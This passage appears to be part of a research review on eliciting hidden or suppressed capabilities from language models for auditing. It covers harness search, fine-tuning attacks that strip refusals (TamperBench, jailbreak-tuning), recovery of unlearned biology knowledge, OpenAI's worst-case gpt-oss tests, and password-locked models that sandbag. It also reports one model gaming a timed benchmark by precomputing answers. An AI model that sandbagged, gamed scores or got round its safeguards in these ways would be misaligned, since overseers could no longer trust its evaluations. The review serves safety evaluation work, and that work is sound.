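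A harness may be so closely fitted to the tasks used in the search that it helps less on others. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested how far the benefit extends, using tasks in which an agent has two to 12 hours to improve a program or a model and gets a score from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 examined how LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, worked on three tasks about making systems more efficient, and revised the harness over four rounds. The researchers then used the final harness, unchanged, on other tasks and with another model.

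| Test of the final harness | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used in the search | +0.12 |
| Other system-optimization tasks | +0.06 |
| System-optimization tasks with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Other kinds of task | No clear gain |

Half the gain disappeared on new tasks of the same kind. This loss is surprising because the harness contained only general advice to find out what the scoring program rewards, try a bigger change when progress stalls, and restore the best version before finishing. Li and colleagues suggest that a search would need a more varied set of starting tasks. Each task was attempted three times, so the smaller gains may also be partly due to chance.

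Advice to study the scoring program can also raise a score without improving the work. In another experiment by the same researchers, models wrote down lessons from one task and read them before the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes led it to compute an answer during a warm-up period and return it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62, although its program was no faster at the computation it was meant to speed up. An auditor should therefore read some of the winning configuration's transcripts before treating a higher score as evidence of capability.

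AutoSaddler's results on new tasks are more encouraging. The training, development and test tasks came from different simulated people's phones on GAIA2 and from different software projects on SWE-Bench Pro. The checks during the search seem to have made this work. When the search ran without development tasks or comparing results before and after each patch, the final harness scored 50.6 percent on GAIA2, below the original's 53.0. One patch in that search added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the model to use it instead of the ordinary message tool. The failure rate on development tasks that the original harness had solved then rose from 8 to 22 percent.

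Other searches have found smaller gains. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which evolved harnesses overfitted the tasks in the search and gave only marginal gains on unseen ones. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a search on a 1.7-billion-weight model tuned for questions about longevity, in which no harness was detectably better than the plain model with its reasoning mode off. On the same benchmark, a search with a 14-billion-weight model found a large gain, but that model's starting score was lower than it would have got by always giving the same answer. Most of such a gain could come from repairing a broken default. Reporting the score of a constant answer alongside the default score would reveal this problem with almost no effort.

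### Does each model need its own harness?

If the best harness differs from model to model, comparing a tuned and an untuned version in the same harness could be unfair to either one. *CoTrace* (2026), which describes a system that alternates between revising a harness and training the model, cites an argument that harnesses are inherently model-specific.

Rankings of harnesses change from model to model, but roughly as one would expect if the harnesses were equally good and luck decided the winner. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three harnesses on seven models. Each harness came first on two models, and two of them tied on the seventh. One repeated run in that paper would have looked like an effect of the harness without a comparison to the first run. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) also reports reversed rankings among four harnesses, whose averages across six models were all between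 0.50 and 0.55.

Some of the larger differences are less likely to be due to chance. In *AutoLab* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in a lightweight harness and 0.64 in one that let it keep testing and correcting its work. GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 in the lightweight harness, much higher than the other models, apparently because it more often solved a problem in one pass.

The best harness can also depend on the task. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long inputs, reports that one harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44 to 100 percent on one task and lowered it from 58 to 42 percent on another. A different harness lowered its accuracy from 44 percent to zero on a third task. An audit that uses a single harness for every task can therefore badly understate a model's capability, even if that harness has the highest average score.

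A harness can be useful for models it was not designed for. When Park and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept the same harness, the score on GAIA2 rose from 30.0 to 35.6 percent. The choice of harness may matter less when a model gets several attempts. Li and colleagues ran three models in up to three harnesses each, and the average score changed by up to 0.055, while the best of three attempts changed by at most 0.035. In that experiment, the harness mainly affected how consistently the models did well. An auditor who is worried that a model could succeed even once should therefore give it several attempts and report the best result as well as the average.

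The most relevant evidence on tuned versions comes from *CoTrace*, which made two tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B. One was fine-tuned on successful attempts at command-line tasks, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. *CoTrace* tested the original model and both tuned versions on 300 programming problems, first in a simple shared harness and then in the harness that the search had selected for each.

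| Version | Shared harness | Selected harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 34.7% | 37.3% | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 24.7% | 35.0% | 10.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% | 4.3 |

In the shared harness, fine-tuning appears to have lowered the model's score by 10 points. In the selected harnesses the difference is only 2.3 points, which could be chance with 300 problems. The fine-tuned version had learned to work in a particular harness, and in the shared one it finished 155 of the 300 problems without submitting a code change. The selected harness reduced this to 64. An auditor who had used only the shared harness might have concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model's programming ability, when much of the problem was that it failed to submit a change.

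This result comes from one model family and one benchmark, so the size of the effect may be unusual. Auditors can still guard against it by running both versions in the original harness and in the harness used for tuning, then comparing each version's best score.

### Do small models gain the most?

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), as cited in *CoTrace*, found that optimizing the harness lets small models recover a large fraction of frontier performance. The paper argues that adapting the harness matters especially for small models because frontier models often do well with general-purpose harnesses. If this is right, a small distilled model could be considerably more capable than its score with a default harness suggests.

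*LongHarness Bench* found that harnesses raised scores most for the models that did worst without them. With its best harness, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0 to 38.5 percent of problems solved, GLM-5.3 from 9.5 to 42.5 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 60 to 68 percent. Qwen's best score was therefore about 57 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, a harness that can run programs may do some of the work that the test is supposed to measure. That work counts as the model's capability if the people an auditor is worried about would have the same tools, and they usually would.

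The search in *CoTrace* produced much smaller gains. With the weights fixed, it raised the number of solved tasks from 77 to 81 out of 102 for a model with 9 billion weights, and from 65 to 66 for one with 4 billion. Repeated runs typically varied by about two tasks. The search also used these 102 tasks to decide which harnesses to keep, so the gain of four is probably a little too high. The gains were small partly because the starting harness was already well tuned.

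A model can also be too weak to benefit. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that the gain from a more complex harness tends to shrink as models improve, but not smoothly. It suggests that the weakest models can't use a complex harness reliably and that the strongest solve many tasks without one, so models of middling strength would gain the most. Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a search will find. A short search on a sample of tasks would be a better guide, especially since Hong and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first three candidates.

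### Searching for unexpected behavior

All of these searches try to raise the score on an existing test. An auditor may also want to know whether any prompt leads a model to behave in a particular way, such as inventing facts or complying with a harmful request. There are far too many possible prompts to try them at random.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model, the investigator, to take a description of a behavior and write prompts that might bring it out in a second model, the target. Training rewards prompts that make the behavior more likely. It also encourages variety, because otherwise the investigator tends to use one strategy for everything. Training takes a lot of computation, but the investigator can then handle new behaviors without a separate search for each.

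On a subset of a standard set of harmful requests, the investigator succeeded on 100 percent against Llama 3.1 8B and 98 percent against Llama 3.3 70B. It got the target to state something false 85 percent of the time. Its prompts were in ordinary language, so a person can read them to see what kind of request the target responds to.

The method can't find a problem that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to describe the behavior first. Some successful prompts also contain the text that the target model is supposed to produce, so an auditor would need to exclude them. The auditor would also need to check the answers for accuracy, since a model can comply with a dangerous request and still give useless instructions.

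## What do searches over fine-tuning settings find?

An auditor of an open-weight model also has to consider the versions other people could make by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, sometimes by accident. Searching over many fine-tuning settings, instead of testing just one, shows how far refusals can weaken or how much suppressed knowledge can return.

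### Why one choice of settings can mislead

The learning rate and the number of training steps together determine how far the weights move. If both are low, the model barely changes, and a tester could mistake this for a strong safeguard. Setting both high can damage the model so badly that its answers are useless. In LoRA, the rank is the smaller dimension of the added matrices (16 in the earlier example), and it limits how complex a change training can make. The data determines what the model learns. The random seed usually sets the order of the training examples and some of LoRA's starting values, so two runs with the same data and other settings can produce different weights.

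These settings interact, and a good combination for one model may be a poor one for another. A single fine-tuning run that fails to weaken a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a review which found that papers on safeguards often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers tested the safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

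The number of fine-tuning steps is also hard to interpret without the other settings, since ten thousand tiny steps may change a model less than a hundred large ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests models trained on filtered data, compares its fine-tuning tests with those in earlier papers but calls the comparison challenging because the models, data, batch sizes and other settings all vary.

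### Seeds and other small changes

Even details that look unimportant can change the result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With some extra runs, this produced 150 versions. They gave each version 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and measured the share it fulfilled.

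The harmless training data raised this share substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another, after the same number of passes through the same data. A researcher who compared two safeguards by testing each once could easily report a nine-point improvement that came only from the seed.

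Part of that spread probably came from sampling. When Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on the same model at a temperature of 0.7, the results varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model refused a request on one attempt and complied with it on another.

The effect of other settings depended on the model and the data. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of fulfilled requests for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether longer fine-tuning makes a model less safe. In these experiments, the share either kept rising after the first pass or stayed at its new, higher level. Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage. The new content in the data therefore seems to matter more than training itself.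 An auditor who wants to predict the effects of customers' fine-tuning should try several datasets.

Rerunning a test removes the effect of lucky sampling, but a seed that produces a more harmful model leaves a set of weights that somebody could keep and share. An auditor looking for the worst case should therefore treat the seed as part of the configuration, keep the most harmful version and retest it. To compare two safeguards, the auditor needs an average over several seeds, which is why Fraser and colleagues recommend multiple runs despite the cost.

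Both of these models are small, and results may differ for models that a company hosts. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

### How TamperBench searches for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to replace single fine-tuning runs with a search. They tested 21 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on the model's safeguards.

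Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal values it computes as it processes text. TamperBench includes nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a well-meaning developer might, and six fine-tune it on harmful data. The ninth changes the model's internal values as it runs, but not its weights.

For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, Optuna ran 40 trials. Every trial trained a copy of the model with a different combination of settings, which included the learning rate, the number of steps, the prompt format and, where it applied, the LoRA rank. The program then ran two tests on the copy:

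- StrongREJECT measures responses to harmful requests. A second language model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of its questions to check whether the model had kept its general ability.

Optuna searched for the highest StrongREJECT score. After the 40 trials, the researchers discarded any in which the MMLU-Pro score had fallen by more than 10 percent of its original value, and reported the most harmful of the rest. A model that started at 45 percent on MMLU-Pro could therefore fall to 40.5 percent and still qualify.

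With eight kinds of fine-tuning, the design required 6,720 trials. The study used one fixed set of settings for the ninth kind of tampering instead of searching, because each run needed seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. Its fairly mild effect on the larger models may therefore understate what it can do.

All 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added protection, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84. The strongest was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). It produced the highest score for 14 models, so a tester who used only this kind would have missed the worst case for the other seven.

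Harmless fine-tuning had a smaller effect, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaging 0.35, compared with 0.85 across the malicious kinds of tampering. In shorter searches on two larger models, harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so there is no sign that larger models are harder to tamper with.

The added protection helped little. The most successful method was TAR (tamper attack resistance), which simulates hostile fine-tuning during safety training so that the model learns to withstand it. TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version. Some of this loss occurred because the model often wrote out its answer without the letter that the scoring code required. A more flexible grader raised the score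 to 24 percent, but the loss was still large.

TamperBench also shows that a weak test can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a safeguard called Booster against mild fine-tuning, which was short and used mostly harmless data. After this fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 without Booster and 0.07 with it. But after full-strength fine-tuning, every protected model in the same experiment still scored at least 0.82.

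### Why the search needs a limit on lost ability

Without the limit on MMLU-Pro, the search can select a model that complies with every request but answers few questions correctly. For example, the settings that gave Qwen3-8B its highest StrongREJECT score under one kind of fine-tuning reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. StrongREJECT may not detect this, since it rewards specific and convincing answers, which can still be wrong. A person with harmful aims would get little practical help from such a model.

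The choice of 10 percent is somewhat arbitrary. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20 percent, the harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. The limit is also hard to apply precisely with 560 questions. A score of 45 percent has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the permitted loss is only 4.5 points, so some borderline cases will pass or fail by chance. An auditor could use more questions and report the worst case at several limits.

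The reported scores could be off in either direction. Optuna's search did not account for the limit, so it may have used many trials on damaged models that the researchers then discarded. A search that penalized lost ability might have found more harmful models within the limit. But Hossain and colleagues do not describe retesting the winners on new requests, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. Even so, luck is very unlikely to explain worst cases like these in all 21 models.

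TamperBench measures willingness more than ability. A high StrongREJECT score does not show that the model's instructions would work. An auditor could also mistake a lower score for a stronger safeguard when the model's answers are just worse. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, even though they refused about equally often, because the smaller model's answers were worse.

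The scores also depend on the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious kinds of tampering when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 0.76 when a fine-tuned Gemma model did. The figure of 0.74 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. An auditor should use a benchmark like this to check whether a model still refuses after tampering, then test the tampered model's ability separately.

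### Recovering unlearned knowledge with a fixed menu

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured ability directly. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each. One more version, which other researchers had published, brought the total to 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 elicitation methods, five that changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model.

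Unlike TamperBench, Che and colleagues chose the settings for each method in advance instead of searching for the best ones for each model. They measured success by accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test that Sondej and colleagues also used. They required each method to produce one change that worked for all the questions, so that a higher score would reflect the model's knowledge and not a change that forced particular answers.

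The table shows accuracy for the original model and four of the unlearning methods. For each method, it uses the version that best combined forgetting with general ability. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

| Version | Before elicitation | Best prompt method | Best tampering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
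| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting trains the model to produce unrelated internal values on hazardous topics. It had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, and lowered accuracy by 44 points. The best prompt method recovered only two of those points, while the best tampering method recovered 40. An auditor who could only change the prompt would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

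Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. Four of the nine fine-tuning runs in their list of settings took 25 or 50 steps, so that figure can't apply to every run. But one run with a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step could hardly teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

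TAR was the exception, since only one of the nine fine-tuning runs had much effect on it. A test with fewer runs could easily have left that one out, and a search might have found settings that worked better. The TAR models also had trouble writing fluently. On a test of conversation, the one in the table scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so its resistance has little practical value.

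### How many elicitation methods does an audit need?

Che and colleagues found that many of their methods gave overlapping information. They made a table with a row for each of the 65 models, a column for each of the 11 methods, and the rise in accuracy in each cell. They applied principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences in a table. Three patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation, much more than they would have if the methods had been unrelated.

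Results from the prompt methods were the most closely related, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resisted one prompt method usually resisted the others. Results from the tampering methods were less closely related. An auditor who has already tried several prompt methods will therefore probably learn more from a fine-tuning run than from another prompt method. But all 65 models came from the same original model, and most were different stages of the same eight training runs, so the correlations could be lower in a more varied group.

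Fine-tuning can also help in an audit of a closed model, where users can change only the prompt, because it may give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt could bring out. For 64 of the 65 models, the best fine-tuning result was at least as high as the best result from the five prompt methods. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt method that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that method on 60 models.

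The estimate may not carry over to other tasks. Results on WMDP-Bio poorly predicted results on a different biology test from the same institute. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the fine-tuning tests for each capability they want to assess.

Trying a fixed set of fine-tuning settings can be enough to show that knowledge is recoverable, but an auditor needs to search over settings to claim that knowledge is gone or that refusals will hold.

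### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also run this kind of test before publishing a model's weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

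They used reinforcement learning to make a version that almost never refused, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while answering difficult questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into software to find a hidden string. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

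The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

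After the cybersecurity training, the score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training could not help by removing refusals. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The researchers tried several other ways of raising the score, including training on successful solutions, but none added more than four points.

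OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

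The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested its competitors without fine-tuning them, so the competitors' worst-case scores could be higher than those reported. The study may also underestimate gpt-oss, because the training sets were fairly small, the harnesses were simple, and the paper describes only mild tuning of the settings used to train away refusals. Running 40 trials at this scale would be extremely expensive, so a developer has to choose between a few long training runs and a broad search over shorter ones.

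Judging a release mainly by how much it adds to what is already available can also miss gradual increases in risk. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one can pass, even as the risk grows to a level that nobody would have accepted in a single release. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

Open-weight models have become much stronger since then. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot claims its open-weight Kimi K3 consistently outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories. The finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is therefore weak evidence about newer releases, which need their own worst-case tests.

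Outsiders did some of this testing on at least one later model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 was tested by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and by Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. It also reports that a version Anthropic had altered refused far fewer harmful requests than the released one. Outside testers can warn governments and users about a model, but the developer can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them.

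## Can search find a capability that a model was trained to hide?

A low score doesn't show that an ordinary model lacks a capability, so researchers test elicitation methods on "model organisms", which are models they have trained to hide one. The researchers can bring out the hidden capability at will, so they know roughly what score a perfect search would reach and can measure how close each method gets.

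Natural examples would be more realistic, but Greenblatt and colleagues say only a few are known. In one example they cite, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### How a password lock works

To make a password-locked model, Greenblatt and colleagues collected answers from a strong model and a weak one, then combined them into a training set:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

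Here x is a question. A model trained on D learns to answer like the strong model when the password is in the prompt and like the weak model when it isn't. For programming, the strong model had 7 billion weights and the weak one had 1 billion. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to imitate the strong model only when given the right one.

The main experiments used four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in programs, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The researchers used separate problems for locking the models, trying to unlock them, and scoring the results. They then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations (examples of correct answers) without the password.

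A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on the three tasks with long answers, but MMLU required a few hundred. An MMLU answer is one letter, so it contains much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorize. On the task of explaining mistakes, the models never quite reached the score they got with the password, probably because they could not imitate the demonstrations well.

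Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked performance in others. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the other branches, and demonstrations of only programming or only mathematics could unlock a model that was locked on both. Unlocking usually carried over even when each subject had its own password, although the results varied by subject on MMLU.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, no matter how many demonstrations they received. This is a problem for audits of very capable models, for which nobody may be able to write good enough demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues say the result also weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

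A tester who can't write a good answer but can recognize one can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round, and a program picked 64 of them, correct ones first, and trained the model on those. After 50 rounds, the model had recovered most of its hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes.

Reinforcement learning worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved a problem. If only 1 percent of the 640 answers are correct, about six of the 64 kept for training will be correct and the rest will be wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

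### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and activation steering with fine-tuning. Steering changes a model's activations, or internal values, while the model runs, usually by adding the same set of numbers to them each time.

They tested ordinary password-locked models and a new kind that they designed to be harder to unlock. The new models also went through circuit-breaking, which trains a model to produce very different activations when the password is missing. Che and colleagues tested a similar technique as an unlearning method.

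On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever the auditor has enough access.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports new tests of several techniques on the multiple-choice models from this work. In prefill, the tester writes the first few words of the model's answer, committing it to state the correct option. Noise injection adds random numbers to the weights to try to disrupt the sandbagging before the capability. The table shows accuracy, and guessing would score about 25 percent.

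| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise injection | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

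All four models are versions of Mistral, and "instruct" means that the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions. No technique in the table does best on all four. Prefill works well on three but brings the fourth only to the level of guessing.

Fine-tuning looks surprisingly weak on the password-locked models, given what Greenblatt and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the new tests used only four demonstrations by default, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. An auditor who fine-tunes on a handful of multiple-choice answers and sees no improvement therefore has very little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

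### Setting activations to their honest values

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because of how earlier researchers applied it. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces one component of the activations with the value it has when the model is answering honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount to the activations.

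A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, h, for every token. The experimenters run the model on about 40 questions, both with and without the password, and average h in each case. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. They also record t*, the average honest value along that direction. When the model runs without the password, the program replaces h with

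h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

The term (h · v)v is the part of h along v. The formula replaces that part with the honest value and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

Changing every layer can garble the model's output, so a program chooses five. It adds one layer at a time, picking the one that brings the model's answer probabilities closest to those it gives when answering honestly. With about 23 candidate layers, this is a small search of about 105 combinations (23 + 22 + 21 + 20 + 19). Changing the chosen layers recovered 17 to 45 percentage points more of the hidden performance than changing five random layers.

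Le and colleagues tested the method on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, four of which are shown in the table. Each figure is the share of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores that a method recovered on new questions. It exceeds 100 percent if the model scores higher than it did with the password.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the value to zero | Noise injection |
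|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |

Across all 11 models, grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent and fine-tuning 90 to 103 percent. Setting the value along v to zero was unreliable because the lock has a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached about 31, which is around 61 percent of the way from locked to unlocked, while zero is only 29 percent of the way.

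The same threshold could explain why adding a fixed amount failed in the earlier work, but the 11-model comparison doesn't include that method. The password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released provide more direct evidence. Among them, grafting recovered 99 and 94 percent of the gap on two Mistral models and 44 percent on a Gemma model. Steering can therefore work on multiple-choice password locks, though not equally well on all of them.

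On programming, grafting recovered 92 to 105 percent in three models that specialize in code, but only 39 percent in a general model, whose programming also got worse when it had the password. These were new locked models, and Le and colleagues do not claim the method would work on harder programming locks.

Grafting mostly failed against circuit-breaking. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting seemed to recover 89 percent of the gap when measured only by the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote out its answers, much of the text was incoherent, and the coherent answers recovered only 35 percent of the gap. An auditor who scores only the answer letters could easily overestimate the recovery.

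Grafting's main weakness as an audit tool is that it needs examples of the model answering honestly. These experiments got them by using the password, which an auditor looking for a hidden capability doesn't have. Fine-tuning doesn't need the password, so the two methods had different information. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, grafting recovered only about 28 percent. Even that estimate used the probability of the correct answer, so it seems to require an answer key.

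Still, the method needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging answers on the two models tested. Pairs from a harmless subject, school science, recovered about 90 percent of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge, as long as the same kind of training had locked both subjects.

### Switching off attention heads

Most language models are transformers, neural networks with many small components called attention heads that move information between tokens. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* looks for heads that behave differently when a model sandbags.

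The researchers gave a model the same 400 questions under two prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other asking it to sandbag by answering wrongly. For each prompt, they measured how closely the outputs of every pair of attention heads varied together and kept the strongest 25 percent of these links. They then sorted the heads into groups with many internal links. When the model sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own group in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest prompt had a smaller effect.

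Next, they switched off the heads that had lost the most links. On MMLU, this raised Mistral-24B's accuracy under the sandbagging prompt from 24 to 53 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 27 to 65 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads had no useful effect. Switching off the chosen heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points across the four models, so these heads seem to matter more for sandbagging than for answering questions.

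The researchers also used four demonstrations to train a small set of added numbers at those heads, which is a very limited form of fine-tuning. The table compares this method with others on MMLU. The ± figures are one standard deviation in accuracy over five attempts.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 15.6% | 73.0% |
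| Noise injection | 33.0% ± 2.8 | 56.5% ± 7.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1% ± 9.4 | 63.6% ± 19.3 |
| Training at the chosen heads | 71.4% ± 2.8 | 70.3% ± 1.3 |

Training at the chosen heads gave more consistent results than full fine-tuning, which helps an auditor who can do only one or two runs. With 16 demonstrations, full fine-tuning did slightly better on Qwen3-32B (73.8 percent compared with 71.5 percent), so the advantage of training at the chosen heads depends partly on having very little data.

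Worked examples in the prompt made Mistral-24B worse, but on Qwen3-32B they did better than either kind of training with four demonstrations. They require no access to the weights, so an auditor should try them before anything more complicated. On the two password-locked Mistral models, prefill alone also did about as well as training at the chosen heads. Prefill scored 57 and 50 percent, while training scored about 52 percent on both.

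One practical advantage of this method over grafting is that the researchers didn't need the password to choose the heads in the models with trained locks. They used prefill instead to get roughly honest behavior. This works only if prefill already recovers some of the capability.

### How much tuning did the methods need?

These comparisons are fair only if no method had much more help than the others in choosing its settings. The table shows what the researchers chose by trying alternatives and what information they used to choose.

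| Work | What the search selected | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, fine-tuning | Number of passes through the demonstrations, from three options | Accuracy on the test questions |
| Le and colleagues, grafting | Five layers, from about 23 | Paired honest and sandbagging runs, without an answer key |
| *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* | The settings of each method | 400 MMLU questions with answers, separate from the test |

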